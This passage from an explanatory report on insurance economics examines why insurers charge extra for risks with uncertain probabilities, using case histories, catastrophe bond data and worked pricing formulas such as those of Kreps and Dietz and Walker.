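Federal rules still required owners to show that they could pay $1 million towards a leak. According to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*, gasoline retailers objected that private cover was scarce and expensive. States responded by setting up their own funds. By one estimate from 1990, these funds charged a tenth of what commercial insurers would have charged for similar risks.

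The state price was a poor measure of cost, so it does not show that the commercial price was ten times too high. Taxes on gasoline distributors paid for part of the state funds, and the money did not always last. In 2005, North Carolina DEQ, the state's environment department, described a backlog of unpaid claims and an apparent structural deficit that an extra $32 million would not fix. EPA's *State Funds In Transition* reported that more and more states were considering changing or closing their funds.

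Cheap state cover also seems to have increased losses. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) followed individual fuel facilities over 14 years, during which one state ended its fund and left owners to buy private insurance. They found that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20 percent, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years, and saved more than $400 million. Private insurers charged according to risk, which gave owners a reason to close or replace bad tanks before they leaked.

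The state funds therefore charged too little. Commercial insurers may also have charged too much in the 1980s, but the tenfold gap does not prove it. Their reluctance looks sensible, since a quarter of the tanks were leaking. They became more useful once they could tell good tanks from bad ones.

### Hurricane Andrew in 1992

Florida's insurers made the opposite mistake and charged too little for hurricane cover. Their loss history covered two quiet decades, which they treated as typical. Several of them failed after Hurricane Andrew struck in August 1992. Two quiet decades were weak evidence, because a storm with a yearly chance of 1 in 50 will be missing from a 20-year record about two times in three.

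Insurers then asked for much higher premiums. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events*, they based the increases on what Andrew had cost them instead of on catastrophe models, and did not consider how likely another such storm was. Florida's regulators refused the increases. The state also barred insurers from cancelling any homeowners' policies, and later limited cancellations to 10 percent of policies in a county and 5 percent statewide in any year. Insurers cut back on new policies instead.

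By early 2004 most insurers thought their Florida rates were close to adequate except in the riskiest areas. Four major hurricanes hit the state that year and two more the next. In 2008 State Farm asked for a 67 percent rate increase, was refused, and announced that it would leave the Florida homeowners' market. It began to return in 2014.

Insurers may have good reasons to raise prices after a disaster. They learn something about the probability from the event, and they have less money left. Kunreuther and colleagues cite a theory in which insurers who have lost capital cannot credibly promise as much cover, so prices rise even if nobody's view of the risk has changed. Doherty and Kleindorfer credit the large improvement in hurricane and earthquake models during the 1990s to demand from insurers after Hurricane Andrew and the 1994 Northridge earthquake.

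The Northridge earthquake is also a reason not to treat past profits as proof of overcharging. In 1993 Kunreuther and colleagues described earthquake insurance as profitable so far, although most insurers were reluctant to offer it widely because they feared that a severe earthquake would bankrupt them. Northridge struck the following January and cost insurers $20.6 billion. A survey by California's insurance department then found that as many as 90 percent of insurers had stopped or restricted sales of new homeowners' policies, which by law had to come with an offer of earthquake cover. The state set up its own earthquake insurer in 1996.

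Insurers are still tempted to trust quiet years. In 2025, for the first time in a decade, no hurricane made landfall in the United States. The president of the catastrophe risk business at Verisk, which sells catastrophe models, warned in *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Now Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually* (2026) that a quiet season can lead insurers to cut rates and keep more risk. Verisk had just raised its estimate of average yearly losses worldwide by $19 billion.

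### Terrorism before and after September 2001

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge, even though terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. After September 11, most of them refused to cover it, largely because reinsurers would no longer share the risk.

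O'Hare Airport in Chicago had separate terrorism cover, so its price is on record. Before the September 11 attacks, the airport paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of cover. Afterwards, insurers offered $150 million of cover for $6.9 million a year. The price per dollar of cover rose about 275 times. If the insurers were charging only the expected loss, and an attack would use up the whole policy, the old price implied a yearly chance of 1 in 6,000 and the new one 1 in 22.

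Insurers probably didn't believe that the real chance was 1 in 22, which would have meant four or five total losses a year across a hundred such sites. But the new price reflected more than ambiguity. The airport could not operate without cover and had few sellers to choose from. Capital was also expensive. At the 10 percent cost of capital used earlier, an insurer with no reinsurance that had to hold the whole $150 million in reserve would need $15 million a year for the capital alone.

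The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed at the end of 2002, required insurers to offer commercial customers terrorism cover on the same terms as their other cover. In return, the federal government agreed to pay part of very large losses, up to $100 billion in total. Congress extended the Act in 2005, 2007 and 2015. It remains the main precedent for public support of a risk that private insurers decline to carry alone. No attack on the scale of September 11 has followed in the United States. Prices since 2002 are a poor guide to insurers' attitude to ambiguity, because the government would largely bear the most ambiguous losses.

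Terrorism also differs from most new risks in that more data may never resolve the uncertainty about it. Doherty and Kleindorfer compare it to a game against an intelligent and malicious opponent, who can react to the precautions insurers and their customers take.

### Cyber insurance and the ransomware losses

Cyber insurers had collected some claims data by 2020, but the risk was changing faster than the data could reflect. Widespread remote working during the COVID-19 pandemic exposed companies with weak security, and attackers increasingly used ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. Insurers had charged too little for the increased risk and immediately raised prices.

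Cyber insurance prices have been falling for some time, and in 2026 claims were rising again. Reinsurance News reported that, according to the rating agency AM Best, the cyber loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, had risen for a second year, to 53 percent. It had not been above 50 percent since the ransomware surge. An AM Best analyst pointed out that this time prices were falling even faster instead of rising in response. *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, from S&P Global Ratings, considers a gradual recovery in prices, but also a scenario in which insurers keep underpricing until a sudden correction like that of 2021.

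A loss ratio of 53 percent means that customers paid about $1.90 for each dollar of claims, with the difference covering expenses and profit. This leaves little room for a large ambiguity load on ordinary cyber policies. It is weaker evidence about extreme losses, because no attack has been severe enough to hit a large share of policyholders at once. S&P Global reported in mid-2026 on insurers' fears that criminals could use AI agents to find and exploit software flaws faster, causing many customers to file claims at the same time.

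### Prices from catastrophe bonds

Insurers rarely publish both a price and the expected loss behind it, but both are available for *catastrophe bonds*. An insurer, called the sponsor, arranges for investors to put up money in advance. The investors earn interest plus an extra payment, the *spread*, and lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster strikes. The spread serves as the premium. A modelling firm estimates each bond's expected loss, and the spread divided by that expected loss is called the *multiple*. Artemis (2026), a trade news service, put the market at $67.6 billion in late November 2026.

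Lane and Mahul (2008), in *Catastrophe Risk Pricing*, analysed 247 bond issues from 1997 to early 2008 and found that, over the long run, investors received 2.69 times the expected loss. The multiple was about 3.3 for American windstorms, 3.0 for American earthquakes and 1.9 for European windstorms.

Multiples have changed a good deal since then. The average multiples in the table are for new bonds and come from Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026).

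| Bonds issued in | Average multiple |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2021 | 2.23 |
| Second quarter of 2023 | 4.82 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.14 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.29 |

Investors in catastrophe bonds received an average spread of 6.63 percent in the second quarter of 2026, of which 3.74 percentage points were above the expected loss. According to AM Best, average spreads fell by 0.96 percentage points between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, even though average expected loss rose by 0.30 points. The agency attributed the difference to abundant investor capital and growing exposure, as Risk & Insurance reported in *CAT Bond Issuance Hits Record High As Reinsurance Capital Floods Market*.

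### How much of the multiple is ambiguity?

Some economists have taken high multiples as a sign of ambiguity aversion. Zhu (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion, Generalized Esscher Transform, And Catastrophe Risk Pricing*, looked at catastrophe bonds issued from 1997 to 2000, whose multiples ranged from 2.28 to 50 and averaged 9.09. Bonds covering the rarest events had the highest multiples, but the multiple had no clear link to the size of the loss if the event happened. Zhu therefore built a model in which investors distrust the estimated frequency of disasters but accept the estimated damage. Zhu (2017) fitted a similar model to bond data and compared it with several others.

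A simpler reason for the high multiples on rare events is that a catastrophe bond ties up the whole sum insured, however unlikely the disaster, and investors want to be paid for that. Lane and Mahul found that spreads were roughly 2.9 percent of the sum insured in an average year, plus 2.33 times the expected loss. Under this rule, a bond with an expected loss of 5 percent has a multiple of 2.9, and one with an expected loss of 0.5 percent has a multiple of about 8. The rule produces a pattern like Zhu's without any dislike of ambiguity, although part of the fixed charge could itself be an ambiguity load. The fixed charge also explains most of the gap between Zhu's average of 9.09 and Lane and Mahul's 2.69, because an average of ratios gives great weight to bonds with tiny expected losses, while Lane and Mahul fitted a line through all the bonds.

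Correlation also affects prices. American hurricanes made up 44 percent of the expected loss in all the bonds Lane and Mahul studied, so one bad season could hurt much of investors' portfolios, while European storms helped to spread the risk. Modellers have studied American hurricanes at least as closely as European storms, so ambiguity alone would not explain why the American multiple was so much higher.

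Multiples also change when the risk stays the same. The reinsurer Swiss Re sold nearly the same risk to investors four times between 2003 and 2007, with an expected loss of about 5 percent each time. The multiple fell from 3.1 to 2.5, rose to 3.5 after Hurricane Katrina, then fell to 2.8. Katrina used up capital, but it may also have made investors trust the models less, and these prices are not enough to separate the two effects.

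Bantwal and Kunreuther (2000), in *A Cat Bond Premium Puzzle?*, simulated hurricane losses for bonds covering the Miami area and found that the bonds paid investors far more for their risk than high-yield corporate bonds. They suggested that ambiguity aversion, loss aversion, and the time and money needed to understand an unfamiliar product might explain the difference. They expected this extra return to shrink if sponsors used simpler, standard terms and reduced the uncertainty about pricing.

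Cyber bonds allow the most direct comparison of a poorly understood risk with better-modelled ones. Artemis' *Cyber cat bond "innovation premium" largely eroded* gives an average multiple of 6.49 for cyber bonds issued in late 2025, against 2.44 for the whole market. Part of that gap comes from the fixed charge, because the cyber bonds covered rarer losses than the average bond. The latest cyber bond from the insurer Beazley had an average expected loss of 1.39 percent and a spread of 8.83 percent. Lane and Mahul's rule, with their lower fixed charge for years when capital is plentiful, would give a spread of about 5.4 percent and a multiple of about 4. The extra 3.4 percentage points are a rough estimate of what investors wanted for taking cyber risk in particular. That estimate may be too low, since the rule comes from 2003 to 2008 and overstates the spread investors accept today on the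 average bond.

Diversification should make cyber bonds cheaper to issue than hurricane bonds, which makes an ambiguity load more plausible for them than for anything else in the market. However, a severe cyberattack might also bring down share prices, which a hurricane usually wouldn't, and investors would want to be paid for that risk even if they knew its probability. The first cyber bonds also required investors to learn a new kind of model.

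The extra payment has shrunk. Beazley's average multiple fell 36 percent, from 10.71 in 2024 to 6.84 in late 2025. Brokers at Gallagher Securities, which arranges such bonds, said the "innovation premium" had disappeared, but Artemis disagreed because cyber multiples were still well above those for property bonds with similar expected losses. Some of the fall reflects cheaper capital, since multiples were falling across the market. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* also reports AM Best's explanation that sponsors had told investors more about their portfolios, models and pricing. That effect is hard to distinguish from a smaller ambiguity load, because better information would reduce the load.

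Investors also seem to charge unfamiliar sponsors more. In the first half of 2026, first-time sponsors paid a multiple 38 percent higher on average than established ones. A market report covered by Artemis attributed the difference to their lack of a track record. Newcomers may also have brought rarer or more concentrated risks, so being unknown probably raised the multiple by no more than 38 percent.

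## How much extra would an insurer with no dislike of ambiguity charge?

An insurer with no dislike of ambiguity would still charge more for many uncertain risks, sometimes several times more. Such an insurer averages the values the probability might have, weighted by how likely each seems, and then prices the policy in the usual way. *Ambiguity and insurance* (Dietz and Walker, 2016) starts from this calculation. Only the part of a premium above the resulting price can be attributed to ambiguity aversion.

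### The average can be far above the best estimate

Suppose an insurer thinks the yearly chance of a loss is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10 percent. The average is 3.7 percent, so the expected loss on a $100,000 policy is $3,700. The insurer's best estimate would probably be the middle value, 1 percent, but the average is higher because 10 percent is nine points above the middle and 0.1 percent is less than one point below it. If the insurer charged $1,000 plus a normal margin, based on that estimate, it would expect to lose money.

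The gap matters most for rare losses, where there is more room for error above the estimate than below it. For example, an insurer may be fairly confident in its estimate but see a 1-in-20 chance that the true probability is 10 percent.

| Best estimate | Average probability | Average divided by best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.595 percent | 5.95 |
| 1 percent | 1.45 percent | 1.45 |
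| 10 percent | 10 percent | 1 |

An insurer with no dislike of ambiguity would raise its price almost sixfold for the rarest loss and not at all for the most likely one. Professionals' prices in surveys follow a similar pattern, so the pattern alone is not evidence that professionals dislike ambiguity.

Hogarth and Kunreuther tried to rule out this explanation in their warranty survey by giving everyone the same best estimate. But an actuary who took seriously the instruction not to trust that estimate had good reason to consider much higher values.

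This load should shrink quickly if customers' losses are independent. When data are scarce, actuaries use credibility theory, which Hogarth and Kunreuther describe as equivalent to Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities from evidence. Suppose the insurer that considered loss probabilities of 0.1, 1 or 10 percent covers 50 customers for a year and pays no claims. That would happen only about once in 200 years if the true probability were 10 percent, so the insurer can nearly rule that value out. Its average estimate falls from 3.7 to about 0.5 percent, below its original best estimate.

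If a single event would hit all 50 customers together, the same quiet year is much weaker evidence that the risk is low. An event with a 10 percent annual chance doesn't happen in nine years out of ten, so the average falls only to 3.5 percent. An insurer of such events can reasonably keep its price high through many years without a claim.

### One unknown probability makes losses move together

Ambiguity can raise the price even when the average of the possible loss probabilities equals the best estimate. Hogarth and Kunreuther give an example with two identical policies. One expert puts the chance of a loss on each at 10 percent, another puts it at 30 percent, and the insurer trusts them equally. If the probability were known to be 20 percent, both policies would have a claim 4 percent of the time. With the two experts, the chance of two claims is the average of 1 and 9 percent, or 5 percent.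 The losses have no physical connection, but a claim on one policy suggests that the pessimistic expert is right, which raises the chance of a claim on the other from 20 to 25 percent.

The same reasoning works for any number of policies, *N*. If the probability *p* were known, the number of claims would have a mean of *Np* and a variance of *Np*(1 − *p*). Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. When *p* is unknown, the total variance is the average of the variances at each possible *p*, plus the variance of the mean *Np* itself:

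**variance of claims = N × E[p(1 − p)] + N² × Var(p)**

E is the average over the possible values of *p*, and Var(*p*) is their variance. The first term comes from ordinary chance, while the second comes from not knowing the probability and grows with the square of the number of policies.

In the running example, suppose the probability is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8 percent, and is the same for all 1,000 customers. The average is still 1 percent. Each value is 0.008 away from that average, so Var(*p*) is 0.000064, and multiplying by 1,000² gives 64.

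| | Probability known to be 1 percent | Probability is 0.2 or 1.8 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from chance | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Variance from the unknown probability | 0 | 64 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 claims | 8.6 claims |
| Claims the insurer must be able to pay | 19 | 28 |
| Capital | $1.9 million | $2.8 million |
| Cost of capital per policy, at 10 percent | $190 | $280 |
| Price before expenses | $1,190 | $1,280 |

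The figure of 28 claims comes from the 1-in-200 survival constraint. Claims would practically never exceed 28 at the lower probability, but would exceed it in about 0.97 percent of years at the higher one. The insurer considers the two probabilities equally likely, so the overall chance of more than 28 claims is about 0.48 percent. With room for only 27 claims, the chance of exceeding that number would be about 0.8 percent, above the 0.5 percent limit.

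Ambiguity therefore adds $90 to the price, or about 8 percent. The increase is still $90 if the insurer counts its premiums towards the claims. That is about a third of the $250 that the actuary's factor of 1.25 added in the same example. But the insurer does need the extra capital, because if it held only the $1.9 million that a known probability would require, its yearly chance of running out of money would be about 17 percent.

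An insurer that cared only about its average profit, and had no survival constraint, would not charge the $90, because the expected loss has not changed. Hogarth and Kunreuther report two other reasons why owners might pay for steadier results. Insolvency is itself costly, and under the American corporate tax code of the time, the tax rate rose with profit at low profit levels, so a company with volatile profits could pay more tax on average.

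### When more policies help

Selling more policies does little to reduce this kind of uncertainty. Clarke (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Insurance*, illustrates the point with an insurer that pays £1 for every head in 100 coin tosses and wants no more than a 5 percent chance of running out. With fair coins it needs a reserve of £58. If half the experts believe the chance of heads is 0.4 and the other half 0.6, it needs £66. As the number of tosses grows, the reserve per toss falls towards 50 pence for fair coins, but never below 60 pence when the bias is unknown.

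In the running example, as the insurer sells more policies, the cost of capital per policy falls towards $100 if the probability is known and towards $180 if it could be either 0.2 or 1.8 percent. The part due to ambiguity therefore falls only from $90 towards $80.

The extra charge shrinks far more if the insurer covers many different risks whose unknown probabilities are unrelated. Suppose the 1,000 policies fall into separate groups, and each group's probability is either 0.2 or 1.8 percent, independently of the other groups.

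| How the 1,000 policies share unknown probabilities | Standard deviation of claims |
|---|---|
| All share one | 8.6 |
| 10 groups of 100 | 4.0 |
| 100 groups of 10 | 3.2 |
| Every policy has its own | 3.1 |

In the last row the ambiguity has no effect at all, because the estimates that are too low cancel those that are too high.

The extra charge also depends on the insurer's other business. If the insurer already has a large, unrelated portfolio whose yearly losses have a standard deviation of $4 million, adding the 1,000 policies with an ambiguous loss probability costs only about $20 more per policy than adding 1,000 with a known probability (using a normal approximation). A large general insurer can therefore cover a new risk more cheaply than a specialist, even if both have the same doubts about it. Clarke observes that many financial institutions specialise in one class of risk and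 so cannot spread its ambiguity.

It isn't always obvious which unknowns two risks share. A satellite and a new drug have few in common, but two coastal cities share any error in the hurricane model if the insurer uses the same one for both.

### Losses that strike all at once

Ambiguity aversion is easiest to isolate when losses are perfectly correlated, meaning that either every customer has a claim or none does. If one expert puts the probability of a claim at 10 percent and another at 30 percent, an insurer that gives them equal weight faces a 20 percent chance that everyone has a claim. It would face the same chance of the same loss if the probability were known to be 20 percent. Ambiguity can't make the losses more correlated because they are already perfectly correlated. An ambiguity-neutral insurer should therefore charge the same price in both cases, however much it fears large losses.

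Hogarth and Kunreuther proved this for insurers that maximise *expected utility*, a measure of average satisfaction that can give extra weight to large losses. The theory also implies that perfectly correlated losses with a known probability should cost more to insure than independent losses with an ambiguous probability. In the survey, the actuaries' average prices for the two cases were nearly the same. When all the computers would fail together, ambiguity raised the average price by about two-thirds, although the theory implied no increase.

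This test removes the effect of correlation but not the effect of a best estimate that is below the average. For a rare failure, a roughly 1-in-13 chance that the true probability was ten times the best estimate would justify a two-thirds increase, but not the ninefold rise in the median price at 1 percent.

### What a survival constraint adds

In 1994, Larry Berger and Howard Kunreuther compared an insurer that maximises expected utility with one that maximises expected profit while limiting its chance of insolvency and how much its results vary from year to year. The utility maximiser would charge for ambiguity only if the ambiguity made the risks in its portfolio more correlated. The profit maximiser could also charge for it under particular assumptions about the ambiguity, and its behaviour fitted the surveys better.

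A survival constraint can produce very large loads without any dislike of ambiguity, because capital requirements can jump. Suppose one event would hit all 1,000 policyholders, and its yearly probability is 0.1 percent. That is below the 0.5 percent limit, so the insurer needs no capital, and the price before expenses is $100. If there is a 1-in-20 chance that the probability is really 10 percent, the average rises to 0.595 percent. That exceeds the limit, so the insurer must hold the full $100 million. The capital costs $10,000 per policy and the expected loss rises to $595, so the price becomes $10,595.

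A survival constraint can also lead an insurer to ignore ambiguity. Suppose the 1,000 losses are independent, and the insurer is almost sure that the probability is 0.95 percent but sees a 1-in-1,000 chance that it is 51 percent. The average is still 1 percent, and the standard deviation is about 16 claims, nearly twice as high as when the probability is either 0.2 or 1.8 percent. But the insurer needs no more capital than if the probability were known, because a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster is too small to break the 1-in-200 rule. The rule leads the insurer to charge for moderate doubt but ignore a remote chance of being completely wrong, so it seems a poor guide for a risk that nobody understands.

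### Customers who know more than the insurer

We have assumed so far that customers know no more about the probability than the insurer does. If they know more, an ambiguity-neutral insurer has to assume that those who accept its price are worse risks than average.

Suppose a third of customers have a 0.1 percent chance of a $100,000 loss, a third have a 1 percent chance, and the rest have a 10 percent chance. Each knows their own chance and will pay up to twice their expected loss, which means $200, $2,000 or $20,000. The insurer can't tell them apart and charges the average expected loss, $3,700. Only the riskiest third buy, and each costs the insurer $10,000 on average. If it lowers the price to $2,000, the middle group buys too, but the average cost is $5,500. No price below $10,000 covers the claims. When nobody knew the probability, the same three values gave an expected loss of $3,700.

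This adverse selection helps to explain why the reinsurers whom Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed tended to refuse a risk if an important fact might be missing, but to accept it at a higher price if experts disagreed. A higher price can cover a higher average probability of loss or the cost of more capital. It works less well against better-informed customers, because each increase drives away the safest of those who remain. An insurer may do better to refuse the risk, or to inspect it before quoting.

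Clarke argues that actuaries' habit of pricing on cautious assumptions is a practical defence against this problem. They sort customers into groups as well as they can, then price each group as if its members were all close to the worst risk in it. In the example above, that rule gives the right price, $10,000. If the customers know no more about their risks than the insurer does, however, the rule would nearly triple the price for no reason.

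Rainfall insurance in poor countries is a useful case because farmers know little more than insurers about future rain. Clarke reports that insurers refused to sell policies based on weather stations without a long enough record, and argues that neither hidden information nor costs can adequately explain this. An ambiguity-neutral insurer would have some reason to charge more, since every policy tied to one station depends on the same unknown probability. Refusing to sell at any price is harder to justify, although a station serving few farmers might not be worth the effort of pricing.

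Customers can hurt an insurer just by buying more when its price is low, even if they don't know their own risk. Kubitza (2017), in *Do consumers benefit from more informed firms?*, models insurers neutral towards both risk and ambiguity and finds that they still need a safety margin. Suppose the true expected loss is $1,000 and an insurer charges its estimate, which is equally likely to be $800 or $1,200. At the lower price it sells 1,200 policies and loses $240,000, and at the higher price it sells 800 and gains $160,000. It needs to charge about $40 more per policy to break even, although its estimates are right on average.

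### The cheapest quote wins

The problem is worse when several insurers compete, because the one that most underestimates the risk is likely to offer the lowest price. This is a form of the *winner's curse*, which analysts first described in auctions of oil drilling rights. Mumpower's *Risk, Ambiguity, Insurance, and the Winner's Curse* (1991) applied the idea to insurance. As Hogarth and Kunreuther summarise the argument, the more ambiguous the probability, the more an insurer should add to its price to protect itself against winning business because it underestimated the risk.

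*Winner's Curse* (2009), by the British actuaries of the GIRO Working Party, works through a simple case in which three people bid for a picture worth £63 million, and each is equally likely to bid £62, £63 or £64 million. The winner pays too much 70 percent of the time, and the average winning bid is £63.7 million. More competition makes the curse worse, and with five bidders the winner pays too much 87 percent of the time. More uncertainty does too. If there are three bidders but their bids range from £61 to £65 million, the average winning bid rises to £64.2 million.

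In insurance the lowest bid wins, so the winner tends to underestimate the expected loss rather than overestimate it. Suppose the true probability in the running example is 1 percent, and three insurers independently estimate it at 0.5, 1 or 1.5 percent with equal chances. Each insurer is right on average and would quote its own estimate of the expected loss. The lowest quote averages about $667, against a true expected loss of $1,000. All three would have to add about $333 for the winner to break even on average. With five insurers, each would have to add about $432.

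These amounts are several times the $90 that the same insurers might need for extra capital, and neither depends on a dislike of ambiguity. The larger amounts depend on the insurers making separate errors. If all of them buy estimates from the same modelling firm, their quotes will be similar and the winner's curse will be weaker, though they may all make the same error.

Richard Thaler (1988) describes an auction of a jar of coins in which the average bid is typically well below the jar's value and the winning bid is above it. Similarly, most underwriters might quote cautious prices for a new risk while customers buy from the few who don't. Surveys of underwriters record every quote, so they probably overstate what customers would pay in a competitive market.

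Caution about unknown probabilities may happen to protect bidders from the winner's curse. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) compares laboratory auctions in which bidders are unsure of an object's value with equivalent auctions in which they are unsure of a probability. People bid significantly less when the unknown was a probability, and the winners suffered less from the curse. But their bids were lower than the theory of rational bidding recommends. If insurers behave similarly, they would charge more than the winner's curse justifies.

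None of this explains the warranty survey, which involved no competing insurers, unless the actuaries were adding a margin out of habit from their ordinary work.

### Managers with one career

A shareholder can own small stakes in many companies, so the failure of one insurer need not matter much to them, but the insurer's managers usually work for only one company. Kunreuther and colleagues cite the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz, who argued that insolvency seriously damages managers' careers and that managers cannot spread this risk as owners can. Managers who share in the profits but face a large penalty for insolvency will therefore run the company more cautiously than its owners would like.

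This gives managers a reason to dislike an unknown probability that many policies share, because it makes a very bad year more likely. That reason disappears when all the losses would strike together, because the chance of ruin then depends only on the average probability. Managers might still dislike ambiguity in that case because they fear blame. Kunreuther and colleagues report an experiment by Curley, Yates and Abrams (1986) in which people avoided ambiguity more when others would scrutinise their decisions. An underwriter who loses money after experts disagreed may find it harder to defend the decision than one who relied on a well-established figure and was unlucky.

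A load that protects managers from blame is rational for them but a cost to owners and customers. It is also hard to tell apart from ambiguity aversion, since both raise the price even when the possible losses and their average probabilities are unchanged.

The table gives the size of each effect in the examples above. The amounts are based on different assumptions, so they can't be added together to get a single load.

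| Reason for charging more | Extra charge per $100,000 policy | What it pays for | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average probability is above the best estimate | $2,700, if 0.1, 1 and 10 percent are equally likely | Higher expected loss | The estimate is already an average |
| Customers share one unknown probability | $90, or about $20 in a large mixed portfolio | Extra capital | Each policy has its own unknown probability, or all losses strike together |
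| The average probability crosses the 1-in-200 limit | $10,000, if one event would hit everyone | Extra capital | The average stays on the same side of the limit |
| Customers know their own risk | $6,300 above the average expected loss, or refusal | A worse mix of customers | Customers know no more than the insurer |
| Customers buy more when the price is too low | $40 | Losses from pricing errors | Sales don't depend on price |
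| The lowest quote wins | $333 with three insurers, $432 with five | Losses from pricing errors | There are no rivals, or all use the same estimate |
| Managers fear insolvency or blame | Depends on their pay and contracts | Protection for managers | Managers bear no more of the damage than owners do |

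## How can a load for ambiguity be calculated?

An insurer can calculate an ambiguity load instead of picking a multiplier such as 1.25. The usual method is to collect several models of the loss and give extra weight to the pessimistic ones. Economists disagree about how much extra weight to give them, and about whether the pessimism should raise the expected loss or only the capital reserve. In the running example of 1,000 policies, the price per policy before expenses can range from under $1,200 to $2,100 depending on these choices.

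### The price when probabilities are known

Most of the methods start from a formula for reinsurers. Kreps (1990), in *Reinsurer Risk Loads from Marginal Surplus Requirements*, defined the risk load as the cost of the extra capital that keeps the chance of ruin the same after the reinsurer accepts a contract as it was before. As Dietz and Walker set it out, the price is:

**premium = L + R × s**

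L is the expected loss on the contract and s is the standard deviation of its losses. The multiple R is:

**R = [yz / (1 + y)] × (S′ − S) / s**

Here y is the cost of capital, and z is the number of standard deviations above its average total loss that the insurer must be able to pay. For a 1-in-200 limit, z is about 2.58 if losses follow a bell curve. S and S′ are the standard deviations of the insurer's total losses without and with the new contract. The formula divides by 1 + y because the profit on the contract also helps to pay claims.

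In the running example, the standard deviation of the group's claims is about $315,000. If the insurer has no other business and capital costs 10 percent, R is 0.23 and the risk load is about $74 per policy. The exact count of claims used earlier gave a higher load, $90, partly because a bell curve understates the chance of a very bad year. If the insurer already has a large, unrelated portfolio with a standard deviation of $4 million, the load falls to about $3. If the new losses have a correlation of 0.5 with that portfolio, the load is about $39.

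Some modellers instead add a fixed multiple of the standard deviation to the expected loss. *Dynamic Financial Analysis (DFA) of General Insurers under Climate Change* (2025) uses a multiple of 0.55, based on a survey. In the running example, that would add $173 per policy regardless of what else the insurer covers, so a well-diversified insurer would charge far more than it needs to cover its capital costs.

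According to Bradley, reinsurers commonly use Kreps's formula to price catastrophes. But the formula needs a single distribution of losses, and reinsurers often have several for catastrophes.

### Capital between the best and worst models

Dietz and Walker keep the basic premium formula, in which the price is the expected loss plus the cost of extra capital, but change how the insurer works out the capital. The insurer starts with a set of models, each of which gives a probability that losses will exceed any reserve x. It then holds the smallest x for which:

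**α × (highest probability that losses exceed x) + (1 − α) × (lowest probability that losses exceed x) ≤ 1/200**

The number α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1 and describes the insurer's attitude to ambiguity. When α is 1, the insurer considers only the most pessimistic model, and when it is 0, only the most optimistic.

α does not change the expected loss, which is an average over all the models, weighted by how likely the insurer thinks each one is to be right. The reason is the insurer's aim in this theory, which is to make the highest expected profit it can without breaking the survival constraint. Ambiguity matters to it only because it might cause ruin.

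*Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance* (Dietz and Niehörster, 2020) gives the same formula but describes the insurer as averaging the highest and lowest estimates of the 1-in-200 loss, instead of averaging the probabilities of ruin. The two calculations agree when α is 0 or 1, but can differ widely in between. The table applies both to the running example, where the yearly probability of a claim is 0.2 percent in one model and 1.8 percent in the other. The price is $1,000 plus 10 percent of the capital.

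| α | Claims covered, averaging probabilities of ruin | Price | Claims covered, averaging 1-in-200 losses | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | $1,060 | 6 | $1,060 |
| 0.5 | 28 | $1,280 | 18 | $1,180 |
| 0.75 | 29 | $1,290 | 24 | $1,240 |
| 1 | 30 | $1,300 | 30 | $1,300 |

As the previous section showed, an ambiguity-neutral insurer that gives the two models equal weight needs to cover 28 claims. With α at 0.5, averaging probabilities also gives 28, but averaging losses gives 18, which is fewer than the 19 the insurer would need if it knew the probability was 1 percent. An insurer that gave the models equal weight and could pay only 18 claims would expect to run out of money in about 22 percent of years. Averaging probabilities, as the formula does, is therefore the better method.

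That version is not very sensitive to α, however. Moving from neutrality to the greatest possible aversion adds only $20 per policy, because the pessimistic model already determines the reserve at α = 0.5. Under the optimistic model, the probability of more than 28 claims is practically zero.

### When α above one half means aversion

Dietz and Walker prove that an insurer with an α above 0.5 holds more capital for a more ambiguous portfolio, and one with an α below 0.5 holds less. The proof assumes that the set of models is symmetric, meaning that every model on one side of a central model has a mirror image on the other. The average of the best and worst models then equals the central model, so an insurer with an α of 0.5 behaves as if it had only that model.

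When the models' estimates are not symmetric, an α of 0.5 does not necessarily mean that an insurer is neutral to ambiguity. Suppose one event would hit every policyholder, and an insurer finds three models equally credible, with yearly probabilities of 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. Their average is 3.7 percent, but an α of 0.5 gives the midpoint of the extremes, 5.05 percent. An α of about 0.36 would match the average, so an insurer with an α of 0.4 would be slightly averse to ambiguity. If nine of ten equally credible models instead gave 2 percent and the other gave 0.1 percent, the average would be 1.81 percent. Matching that average would require an α of 0.9, so an insurer with an α of 0.8 would be ambiguity-seeking.

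Dietz and Walker's rule also does not account for how credible the extreme models are. In the previous section, an insurer that saw a 1-in-1,000 chance of a 51 percent claim probability needed to cover only 19 claims. Under the rule, with an α of 0.5, it would need to cover about 547, and the capital alone would cost about $5,470 per policy. This gives such a remote possibility far too much weight, so an insurer using the rule needs to choose carefully which models to include.

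### A formula for the ambiguity load

Dietz and Walker also extend Kreps's formula. Suppose all the models agree on how widely losses vary around their average but disagree about the average itself, and the insurer thinks every average within a certain range is equally likely. The price is then:

**premium = L + R × s + √3 × (2α − 1) × [y / (1 + y)] × m**

The last term is the ambiguity load. Here m is the standard deviation of the models' expected losses on the contract, and √3 times m is half the width of the range. The load is zero when α is 0.5 and negative when α is lower.

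If the expected loss in the running example could be anything from $200 to $1,800 per policy, the ambiguity load is $73 at an α of 1 and $36 at 0.75. Adding the $73 to the $74 risk load roughly doubles the total load. If the insurer thinks values near the middle of the range are more likely, √6 replaces √3 and m is smaller, but the ambiguity load is still $73 because, for a given α, it depends only on the two ends of the range.

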